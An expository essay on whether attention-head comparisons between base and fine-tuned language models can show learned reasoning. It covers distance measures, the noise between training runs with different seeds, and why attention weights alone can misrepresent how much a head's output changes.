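# Attention-head analysis of fine-tuned language models, and whether it can show learned reasoning

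## Attention heads, fine-tuning and what "learned reasoning" would mean

Attention-head analysis of a fine-tuned language model compares a base model with a version trained further on some task. Researchers run both on the same text and look for differences in their attention heads, the small parallel units that copy information from earlier words to later ones. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers use it to explain why a model does better at mathematics or logic after further training. Some also take the altered heads as evidence that the model has learned to reason. For example, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads that "emerge" in reasoning models during training. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what a head is, what fine-tuning can alter in it, and what "learned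 reasoning" means.

### Inside a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original one plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

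Each layer has a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP. Only the heads move information between positions in the text. The MLP takes the vector at each position separately, maps it into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and maps it back. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model, has 1,152.

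A head contains four learned weight matrices. Three of them convert each token's residual stream into a query, a key and a value. The query at the current token encodes which features of other tokens are relevant to it, and the key at each earlier token encodes the features that token has. Where the two match, their dot product is large. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q and the keys as the rows of K, the attention pattern is

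A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the row's total, so that every row of A is positive and sums to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors; very large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely moves it. Before the softmax, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

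The pattern only gives proportions. What the head adds to the residual stream is

head output = A V W_O

The rows of V are the value vectors, the content that each token supplies. The attention pattern A mixes them, and the output weights W_O convert the mixture to residual-stream coordinates. As Elhage and colleagues point out, where a head reads from (queries and keys) is separable from what it moves (values and output weights). The attention maps that most papers print show only A.

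Every head and every MLP adds to the same stream, so *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can write the final scores as a sum with one term for each component. That makes it meaningful to ask what a single head contributed. The sum captures only the head's direct contribution, but later layers also read what the head wrote, and its effect through them can be larger.

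### One sentence through one head

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and across 100,000 such sentences the model scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time. A few attention heads in late layers, which Wang and colleagues called "name mover heads", are partly responsible for this.

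For example, at the final token, "to", one of these heads might have a query that matches the key of "Mary" with a score of 3, each "John" with a score of 1, and the other eleven tokens with a score of 0 (these scores are invented). The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 (twice) and 1 (eleven times), which sum to 36.5. "Mary" gets a weight of 0.55, each "John" gets 0.07, and the other eleven tokens share the remaining 0.30. The head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, and W_O writes a vector that raises the score of "Mary" as the next token. The real name mover heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed names through their value and output weights. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

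"Mary" gets the higher score because some earlier heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others then write a signal into the stream at "to" that changes the name mover's query so that it matches "John" less well. Suppose training disabled that signal and the score for both occurrences of "John" rose to 3. The attention weight on "Mary" would drop from 0.55 to 0.28, even though the name mover's own parameters had not changed.

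The mechanism depends on MLPs as well as attention heads. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP after the first layer, but failed when they removed all of them together.

### What fine-tuning does

A base model fresh from pretraining continues text. Fine-tuning turns it into something that answers questions, or makes it better at a particular kind of question. The main methods, most of which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers at length, differ in the signal they train on:

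- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example questions with good answers, and normally counts errors only on the answer.
- Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If those outputs are worked solutions, this amounts to SFT with a machine as the author.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better answer relatively more probable without first training a separate model to give out rewards.
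- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers and then raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. In mathematics the reward often comes from a program that checks the final result.

GRPO, a common RL algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each answer with other answers to the same question. An answer's training weight, or advantage, is its reward minus the group's average reward. Most versions then divide this difference by the group's standard deviation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, calculate these weights for groups of five, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If one answer is correct, it gets +1.79 and the four wrong ones get −0.45 each. If four are correct, they get +0.45 each and the wrong one gets −1.79. If all five are right or all five are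 wrong, the group contributes nothing. Training therefore pushes hardest on rare successes and rare failures. This kind of reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

LoRA restricts how fine-tuning changes the weights, and it can be combined with any of these methods. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small addition to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA with an inner dimension of 64 on every linear layer of their models.

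None of these methods normally adds a head or removes one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads after fine-tuning, as it did before.

### Four meanings of structural change

When a paper reports a "structural" change in a model's attention, it can mean changed weights, a changed attention pattern on the same text, a changed head output, or a changed effect on the answer, but not a different number of parts. These are easy to confuse, and any of them can occur without some of the others.

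Changed weights are the weakest evidence of learned reasoning, because full fine-tuning changes nearly all of them and LoRA applied to every layer affects every head. Some weight changes have no effect. For example, applying the same rotation R to a head's query and key matrices leaves its attention pattern unchanged, since QR(KR)ᵀ = QKᵀ.

Most comparisons report changes in attention patterns. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) maps these changes head by head in a model that processes a document together with a search query. After fine-tuning, attention between document and query is stronger in layers 8 to 22, while attention to matching words generally falls from layer 11 on. As the name mover example shows, a head's pattern can change because an earlier part of the model changed, so a map of changed patterns does not show which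 weights are responsible.

Training can change a head's output without changing its attention pattern, by altering the values or the output weights. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) examines these weights in a toy model with a single attention layer. After fine-tuning, one head's combined value-and-output matrix had changed significantly, from linking types of relation with attributes to linking attributes of one type with each other, while another head's matrix had barely changed. Attention maps do not show this kind of change. A head's pattern can also change with little effect on its output. For example, if a text mentions "Mary" twice and the two value vectors are nearly alike, a head can shift its attention from one mention to the other and produce almost the same output.

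A claim about learned reasoning needs the last meaning, a changed effect on the answer. Researchers have to intervene to establish it, for instance by removing the head and measuring what the model can no longer do. A change in a head's output often doesn't affect the answer, because later layers may ignore it or other heads may compensate. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that start moving names only when the regular name movers are disabled. A head's effect can also grow with no change in its output, if a later layer starts to use that output differently. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount that researchers have replaced a model's attention weights with dramatically different ones and obtained identical predictions. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance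 in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that the layers whose attention changed most were not necessarily those that mattered most to the task. In models that reason about images, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports a consistent rise in attention from reasoning text to the image in the middle and late layers, but inconsistent gains on specific skills.

The heads that *Thinking Sparks!* calls "emergent" already existed in the base model. They are emergent only in their effect, because they newly belong to the circuit, the subset of components to which the analysis attributes the task. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* that fine-tuning for reasoning reorganises a model globally, but their claim is about how its hidden state moves between distinct regimes over the course of an answer, not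 about any head.

### Learned reasoning and its rivals

The claim of learned reasoning is that fine-tuning gave the model a general procedure for solving new problems, and that the base model lacked it. "General" means that the procedure works on problems that differ in content and form from those in training. "Procedure" means that intermediate results feed later ones, so corrupting a step should corrupt the answer. "Lacked" is harder to define. A base model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts has the ability in some sense, and training that raises the rate to one in two is valuable whether or not it counts as learned reasoning. The claim is clearest when the base model cannot solve the problem with any reasonable prompt or number of attempts.

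Scores on a reasoning test can rise for several reasons other than learned reasoning, the most serious being that training made an existing ability easier to reach. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which has thinking and no-thinking modes selected by a few tokens in the prompt. They ran GRPO in the no-thinking mode, and accuracy in that mode on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Before this training, the model already scored 0.74 in its thinking mode, so the increase alone does not show that it learned to reason. *Thinking Leakage* (2026), a separate audit of the same phenomenon, concludes that unlocking such an ability is not by itself an improvement in capability.

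Lambert generalises this into an "elicitation" view, on which fine-tuning draws out potential that pretraining created. For example, OLMoE, a small open model, rose from an average of 35 to 48 on popular benchmarks when its developers redid the fine-tuning and left most of the pretraining alone. Lambert limits the view to light training recipes. I think this limit matters because RL takes a growing share of the computing budget, and base models that practise on some mathematics problems then score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests. Elicitation is a hypothesis to check in each case rather than assume.

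A change in writing style can also be mistaken for reasoning. During training, Qwen3-8B's answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. Such text looks like deliberation whether or not the checking affects the answer. But writing out intermediate steps can let a model solve problems it could not solve by answering directly, so style is a rival explanation only where the answers would be as good without it.

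A model can memorise an answer if the test problem, or a close copy, was in its training data. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers for the wrong reason. For example, a model that always repeated the first name in the sentence would complete the Mary and John example correctly, but would fail if the sentence began "When John and Mary".

The most mundane alternative to learned reasoning is that the model has become better at finishing or formatting its answers. Zhu and colleagues, like many others, grade only the last answer that the model places in a marked box, and count a response without a box as wrong. A model can therefore score higher by learning to use the box, or to stop before it reaches its length limit, without getting better at mathematics.

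### From a changed pattern to a new ability

To get from a comparison of attention heads to learned reasoning, a researcher has to establish five statements:

1. The head's attention pattern changed on the same text.
2. The change exceeds noise, including the differences between training runs that vary only in their random seed.
3. The head matters to the answer.
4. What the head does is reasoning.
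5. The reasoning is new.

Each can fail even when the ones before it hold. For example, a pattern can look like reasoning but depend mostly on position. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests for this by shuffling the sentences of a model's written reasoning and checking whether attention responds to the content or only to the region of text. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, showed a content-related gap of 7 to 19 percentage points. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B showed a gap of 0 to 6 points, which the paper classifies as purely positional.

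Zhu and colleagues copied the output of a single head from the RL-trained Qwen3-8B into the original model. This reproduced 44% of the shift that training had caused in the model's internal state, measured along the direction that separates its thinking and no-thinking modes. The head therefore carries part of the change from training. But it is also one of the few heads that attend strongly to the empty thinking block, the part of the prompt that puts the model in no-thinking mode. The most natural reading is that the head carries a mode signal and that the reasoning happens elsewhere, in mechanisms the model had before RL training.

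## Measuring how attention changes between two versions of a model

To measure how attention changed, researchers run the base model and the fine-tuned model on identical text, record every head's attention pattern in both, and compute a distance between the two patterns. They usually show the results as a heat map with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Several choices in this procedure affect which heads appear to have changed, and it is hard to tell whether a change exceeds noise without knowing how much attention patterns would differ between two runs of the same training.

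### From two patterns to one number

Both models have to receive identical tokens. Fine-tuned models sometimes come with extra special tokens, so comparing the token lists is safer than comparing the text. Both models then process the whole text in one pass, without generating anything. Most fast implementations of attention never store the attention patterns, so recording them usually requires a slower implementation.

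For a text of T tokens, each head produces a table with T rows, and each row is a probability distribution over the tokens that the head can read. Write p for row t in the base model, q for the same row in the fine-tuned model, and d for some distance between distributions. The head's change on this text is

D = (1/T) Σₜ d(pₜ, qₜ)

The researcher then averages D over many texts, and sometimes over all the heads in a layer. The attention patterns are very large, so it is easiest to compute the distances during the run and save only the averages. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, which produce about 4 billion attention weights for a 2,700-token answer.

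Four measures are common. To illustrate them, suppose an attention row over three tokens is p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the base model and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) after fine-tuning.

- Cosine similarity treats the rows as vectors and measures the angle between them: Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²). It is 1 for identical rows and 0 for rows that attend to entirely different tokens. Here it is 0.82.
- Entropy measures how widely a single row spreads its attention: H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Here it rises from 0.80 to 0.94.
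- Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the weight moved times the distance moved. If distance means the number of token positions, this is Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|, where Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the running totals of p and q up to token i. Here 0.3 of the weight moves by one position, so the distance is 0.3.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the weights as ratios: KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

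In the example, the first token adds 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.39 to the KL divergence, the second adds 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.18, and the third adds nothing. The total is 0.21 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Swapping p and q changes the first two terms to −0.224 and 0.458, for a total of 0.23. Because the order of p and q affects the result, a paper that uses KL divergence should state the order.

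KL divergence is also very sensitive to weights near zero. If a token's weight falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, that token alone adds 0.1 × ln(1000) = 0.69 nats, more than three times the total for the example above, in which almost a third of the attention moved. (The tokens that gain the lost weight lower the sum slightly.) If the two versions are swapped in the formula, the same token contributes almost nothing. Long texts contain many tiny weights, so an average KL divergence can mostly reflect tokens that went from a little attention to practically none. If rounding turns a weight into exactly zero, the divergence becomes infinite. One remedy is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each row with the average of the two rows and averages the results. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds 0.69. It gives 0.054 for the example and only about 0.034 for the token that nearly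 vanished.

The other measures have limitations too. Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention, so it stays the same when a row changes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Earth mover's distance depends on how the distance between tokens is defined. If it is defined by position, moving 0.3 of the weight to a token 100 places away scores 100 times as much as moving it to a neighbour, even if both destination tokens are the same word.

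### Early measurements in BERT

These methods are older than the current interest in reasoning. Researchers first used them on BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, which people typically fine-tuned to classify text.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a BERT model with 12 layers and 144 heads on seven language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. For each head, they flattened the attention pattern into a vector, computed the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after fine-tuning, and averaged it over up to 1,000 examples per task. The last two layers changed most on every task except detecting duplicate questions on Quora. Fine-tuned BERT scored 35.9 points higher on average than the pretrained model, and Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the last two layers encode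 the task-specific features behind this gain.

I don't think the measurement alone supports that conclusion. Changes in early layers also alter the attention patterns of later heads, so small changes can accumulate with depth. The last layers could then show the largest differences even if training had barely changed their own weights. Li and colleagues also later found that the layers whose attention changes most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most.

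Flattening also gives more weight to rows with sharply focused attention, because their vectors are longer. For example, half of a head's rows might put all their attention on the first token both before and after training, while the other half spread it evenly over 50 tokens before training and over 50 entirely different tokens after. The flattened patterns would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which looks like no change, but the average of the row-by-row similarities would be 0.5.

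Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, found that how attention changes during fine-tuning can depend on which token vectors the final classifier uses. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, once with a classifier that used only the first token's vector and once with a classifier that used the mean of all the token vectors. They measured the first token's attention with entropy and earth mover's distance, averaged over the heads in each layer and over the test sentences.

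When the classifier read only the first token, attention entropy rose strongly in the last three layers, and the earth mover's distance from the base model was greatest in the last two. When it read the mean of all the tokens, both changes were much smaller, and entropy in the last layer fell. The task and the base model were the same. The natural explanation, which Mosbach and colleagues give, is that when the classifier read only the first token, that token had to collect information from the whole sentence, so it spread its attention more widely. The large change therefore came from where the classifier took its input, and it is poor evidence that the model had learned more about grammar.

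### Recent uses

*DeformAr* (Younes, 2025), a doctoral thesis, examines why models that find names of people, places and organisations do worse in Arabic than in English. It compares the pretrained and fine-tuned models in two ways. The first is the cosine similarity of each head's flattened attention patterns, averaged over the test data, as in the BERT study. The second is the cosine similarity of the head's query, key and value matrices. Together, these measures help separate changes in the head itself from changes that earlier layers passed on to it.

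Other researchers track one kind of attention instead of the whole pattern. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied when models that answer questions about images attend to the image again during a long written solution. For each generated token, they summed the attention weights on the image's tokens and averaged the sums over the heads in the middle third of the layers. They then calculated how much this value rose relative to its average over the previous 16 tokens, counting a fall as zero. For example, if the recent average was 0.10 and the current value is 0.16, the relative rise is 0.6. They call such a rise a visual revisit.

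Revisits seem to affect the answer. When Kang and colleagues blocked attention to the image at the revisit peaks, accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of whether a model's answers fit the picture, dropped by 4.8 points on average over three models. Blocking it at random other positions lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. RECAP is a variant of GRPO that uses revisits to set how much credit each step of a successful answer gets.

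To see what training changed, Kang and colleagues calculated the share of attention at revisit peaks from the ten heads that contributed most. In one of the three models, this share was 34% after supervised fine-tuning, 38% after ordinary GRPO and 54% after RECAP. The GRPO increase is barely larger than its reported uncertainty of plus or minus 3 points, while the RECAP increase is much larger. The ranking of heads was also fairly stable across independently trained models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.74.

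The measure is specific enough to interpret, which is an advantage over a general distance between attention patterns. But it is an average over answers that the models wrote themselves, so some of the difference between the heads could come from differences in the text.

### Choices that change the result

If each model writes its own answer, the two attention patterns have different rows and columns and can't be compared entry by entry. Only summaries such as entropy can be compared, and these depend on the length of the text. Training often makes answers longer, as it did for Zhu and colleagues. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would have an entropy of 7.9 at the end of a 2,700-token answer and 8.9 at the end of a 7,200-token one, even though the head had not changed. It is cleaner to feed the same finished text to both models. Text written by the fine-tuned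 model may be unusual for the base model, so it is best to run the comparison on both models' answers and check that the same heads stand out.

The chat template, the set of fixed markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, can cause a similar problem. A base model is often run on plain text, while its fine-tuned version is trained on text with the markers. If each model gets its usual format, some of the measured difference comes from the markers. If both get the template, the base model may be processing tokens that were rare in its pretraining data. A few template tokens can have a large effect, as the ones that switch Qwen3-8B's thinking mode do. Again, the simplest check is to measure with and without the template, giving both models the same tokens each time.

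Averaging over positions can hide a change that occurs in only a few of them. In *Pretrained Transformers for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Lukovnikov, Fischer and Lehmann (2020) fine-tuned BERT to answer questions from a database of facts and averaged the attention patterns of all 144 heads. The averaged pattern looked much the same before and after, except in the row for the special token at the start of the input, from which the classifier reads. Before fine-tuning, this token attended mostly to punctuation. Afterwards, in "Who wrote Gulliver's travels?", its attention shifted towards "wrote", the word that identifies the relation. The researchers inspected only a handful of examples by hand, but averaging over positions dilutes any change confined to a few of them. In a 500-token solution, a head whose attention changes by one nat at a single decisive token and nowhere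 else has an average change of 0.002 nats.

In models that read from left to right, early rows also lower the average difference. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is always identical in the two models, and the next few rows have little room to differ. Researchers can avoid this by measuring only at positions that matter for the task, such as the last token before the answer. They should choose these positions before looking at the results, because trying many and keeping the best one makes a chance finding more likely.

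In BERT, the special tokens that open the input and separate sentences receive most of the attention. Kovaleva and colleagues found that fine-tuning increased some heads' attention to nouns, to direct objects and, on one task, to negations, but that these weights were negligible next to those on the special tokens. Lukovnikov and colleagues plotted attention to the special tokens as zero because it would otherwise have dominated the plots. In models that read from left to right, the first token often receives most of the attention.

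Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token before and after training, and the remaining 0.1 moves from one word to another. The cosine similarity between the two attention patterns is 0.99. Removing the first token and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 lowers it to 0. Both values are correct, but the rescaled one doesn't show how much attention moved. It would still be 0 if the head gave 0.99 of its attention to the first token and only 0.01 moved. It makes sense to report both.

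### How far apart two runs of the same training lie

Even if all these choices are sound and a head shows a clear difference between the base model and one fine-tuned model, that difference combines the effects training has every time with the effects of chance in that run. The chance comes mainly from the order of the examples and, for LoRA, from the random starting values of the added matrices. A second run with a different random seed would therefore give a somewhat different model.

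*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the second part. Chen, Le and colleagues compared features from a sparse autoencoder rather than attention. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a few active features out of many thousands, here 50 out of 32,768. They ran Qwen3-1.7B on 500 passages of general text and recorded the features active at the last token in layers 14 and 22. A layer-14 feature and a layer-22 feature are strongly linked if both tend to be highly active on the same passages. The 10,000 strongest links form a graph. The distance between two models is the share of distinct links across their two graphs that appear in only one.

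The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was light, with 29 steps of LoRA on 900 examples of function calling, in which the model writes calls to software tools. Chen and colleagues ran it once, then four more times with new seeds. They did the same with DPO and GRPO, and repeated the SFT experiment on a larger model. The rerun band is the range of distances between runs of the same recipe. A run is outside the band if its distance from the base model is greater than the largest distance between any two reruns.

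| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT replaces about 300 of the 10,000 links, and two SFT runs that are identical except for their seed differ in about 180. If someone compared the base model with a single run and interpreted each replaced link, many of the changes they interpreted would be due to chance.

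SFT still stands out clearly. Its distance from the base model is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns, and the result holds on both models. Light GRPO does not stand out, although it raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems by 0.36 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.50). Chen and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that RL improves behaviour while leaving the inside of the model almost unchanged. They measured accuracy on function calls but distance on general text, and when they tried to measure distance on function calls, their method could not detect even SFT.

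A result inside the band doesn't rule out a real change. Suppose training moves every run the same distance m in the same direction, and chance moves each run a further distance s in its own direction. The squared Euclidean distance is then about m² + s² between the base model and a run, and about 2s² between two runs. The run falls outside the band only if m is larger than s, so this test would miss a smaller shared change even though it is real and reproducible.

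The DPO results were messier. Of 4 runs, 3 were outside the band after 12 steps, 1 after 29 and 3 after 60, although the average distance hardly changed. An earlier version of the analysis had given counts of 0, 2 and 4, which looked like an effect that grew with training. Chen and colleagues withdrew that interpretation after finding that they had built some graphs on a different type of GPU. Rebuilding a graph from the same model on other hardware changed it about as much as changing the seed did.

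They also found that links in the GRPO models concentrate on a few features, far more than in a randomly shuffled graph. This is not an effect of RL, because the base model, which had no RL, has the same concentration. In the base model, the top 1% of active features in layer 22 receive 42.7% of the total link weight. Comparing the GRPO models with the base model avoids mistaking the concentration for an effect of RL. The comparison takes almost no extra work and requires no rerun.

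A result outside the band does not show that the model computes anything differently. Chen and colleagues disrupted the features behind the links that only the SFT graph contains. This changed the SFT model's output more than disrupting comparable random features did, by a factor of 12 on average and 3.5 at the median. But at two of the three graph sizes tested, their effect, relative to that of features specific to the base graph, was smaller in the SFT model than in the base model. If fine-tuning had built a new mechanism out of them, one would expect their relative effect to be larger in the SFT model.

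### How much a handful of reruns can prove

Chen and colleagues prove that k reruns can't establish a p-value below 1/(k+1), however large the effect. With four reruns the limit is 0.2, so they can't establish the very small probability of chance that an effect of 17.8 standard deviations suggests.

The null hypothesis is that the base model is interchangeable with the k reruns, as if it were another run of the same recipe. A model is the odd one out if it is further from every other model than any two of the others are from each other. At most one model can be the odd one out. If A and C both were, then for any third model G, A would be further from G than C is, and C would be further from G than A is, which is impossible. Under the null hypothesis, all k+1 models are equally likely to be the odd one out, so the chance that it is the base model is at most 1/(k+1).

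With four reruns, this gives a p-value of 1/5. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, all of which fell outside it, for a p-value of at most 1/21. Counting distances instead of runs doesn't help, because the six pairs among four runs share runs and are not independent evidence. The 17.8 still describes how large the effect is.

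Comparing two recipes takes less compute. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base model than all four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, a separation this complete would occur with probability at most 1/35. But this shows only that the recipes had different effects, which could come from the learning rate as well as the method, since both differed.

The assumption that the base model and the runs are interchangeable is an idealisation, because every run starts from the base model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the bound is conservative for their data.

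### A rerun band for attention heads

The experiment covers one small model, a short and narrow training recipe, and general text. Its numbers don't carry over to attention, and Chen and colleagues point out that longer RL on mathematics is outside its scope. But nothing in the band depends on sparse features, so the same test works for attention distances:

1. Fix the texts, the template, the positions and the distance measure in advance. The proof needs a distance that is the same in both directions, which rules out plain KL divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence, earth mover's distance and one minus cosine similarity all qualify.
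2. Fine-tune the base model k times, changing the seed for both the data order and the LoRA starting values.
3. For each head, compute the k distances from the base model to a run and the k(k−1)/2 distances between runs, all on one type of GPU.
4. Count a head as reproducibly changed only if every distance from the base model exceeds the largest distance between runs.

Suppose, for example, that with four runs a head's six distances between runs range from 0.010 to 0.016. If its distances from the base model range from 0.021 to 0.024, the head passes. If they range from 0.013 to 0.040, it fails, although a researcher who had only the run at 0.040 would have reported a large change.

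Training several comparable runs takes little compute for short supervised fine-tuning, but it may be unaffordable for large RL runs, and developers usually publish only one model per training stage. Chen and colleagues had this problem with Tulu 3, a public series of models that covers each stage. It contained only two comparable RL runs, so the lowest p-value they could obtain was 1/3.

Testing each head separately also creates a multiple-comparison problem. If fine-tuning had no systematic effect on any of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, a 5% threshold would still flag about 58 of them by chance. With four reruns, the false-positive rate for each head can only be guaranteed to be at most 1/5, so as many as 230 heads could pass by chance. A published list of 30 "changed" heads is therefore weak evidence unless it also includes the number expected by chance. False positives may also cluster, because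 heads in the same layer take the same residual stream as input. A random shift in an earlier layer can push many of them over the threshold together and create what looks like a meaningful pattern on a heat map.

The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/1,152, or about 0.00004. Reaching that threshold would take more than 23,000 reruns. It is more practical to test the model as a whole first, with a single number such as the average distance over all heads. A researcher can also use the reruns to estimate how many heads pass by chance, by treating each rerun in turn as if it were the base model and counting the heads for which it is the odd one out. If the real base model is the odd one out for 400 heads and no rerun is for more than 30, most of the 400 are probably genuine, though the count does not identify which ones. To identify individual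 heads, a researcher can pick candidates from one set of runs and test only those on a fresh set. The list is then much shorter, so there are far fewer chances for a false positive.

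## What attention weights leave out

If a head passes the rerun test, training reliably changes its attention pattern. The test doesn't measure how much the head's output changes, because the output also depends on the vectors that the pattern mixes.

### Weight times length

At any given token, a head's output is a sum with one term for each token it can read:

output = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

Token j contributes αⱼf(xⱼ) to a head's output, where αⱼ is the attention weight on the token and f(xⱼ) is the token's vector after the value and output weights have transformed it. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a comma whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a name whose transformed vector has length 5. The comma contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the name one of length 0.5. The comma appears nine times as important as the name on an attention map, but the name contributes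 more than five times as much to the output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring ‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, the length of each transformed input vector f(xⱼ) after it is multiplied by its attention weight αⱼ. They tested this on pretrained BERT with 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Before weighting, the standard deviation of the vector lengths within a head was on average 22% of their mean, and in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

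The 22% spread in vector length matters more than it would if length and attention weight were unrelated, because the tokens with the most attention tend to have short vectors. For BERT's separator token, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06, so an attention map would not show that BERT discounts common words.

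Length is also a limited measure because it ignores direction. Two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions cancel out, although both look important by length.

### Attention sinks

Each row of an attention pattern sums to 1, so a head must always attend to something. When nothing in a text is relevant to a head, it typically puts most of its weight on a token that occurs in every text, such as the first token or a separator. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. If the sink's value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

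BERT's separator token receives very large attention weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that it contributes little to the output. This supports an older hypothesis that attending to the separator is a "no-op", meaning it does nothing. It would also explain an earlier finding that changing the size of these weights does not affect how BERT fills in missing words.

Sinks can make a before-and-after comparison of attention weights understate or overstate the change in a head's output. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on a sink with a vector of length 0.1, and 0.05 on a word with a vector of length 5. After fine-tuning, the weights are 0.85 and 0.15. Only a tenth of the attention has moved, but the word's contribution has tripled, from 0.25 to 0.75. In another head, fine-tuning might move 0.6 of the attention from the first token to a comma, where both have vectors of length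 0.1. The heat map would show a large change, although the output has moved by at most 0.12. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length handles both cases without requiring researchers to decide in advance which tokens are sinks.

### Effective attention

Different attention weights can also produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. The attention row (0, 1, 0) gives an output of 2, and so does (0.5, 0, 0.5), because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The two rows put weight on entirely different tokens, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of 0.69, even though the head's output is the same.

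Adding a vector x to a row of attention weights does not change the head's output if xV = 0, where the rows of V are the value vectors. These vectors x form the left null space of V. With T tokens and d-dimensional value vectors, this space has at least T − d dimensions, so it contains nonzero vectors whenever T is greater than d. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions and Qwen3-8B's have 128. At the end of a 2,700-token answer, a row in Qwen3-8B has 2,700 weights, but changing them affects the head's output in at most 128 independent directions.

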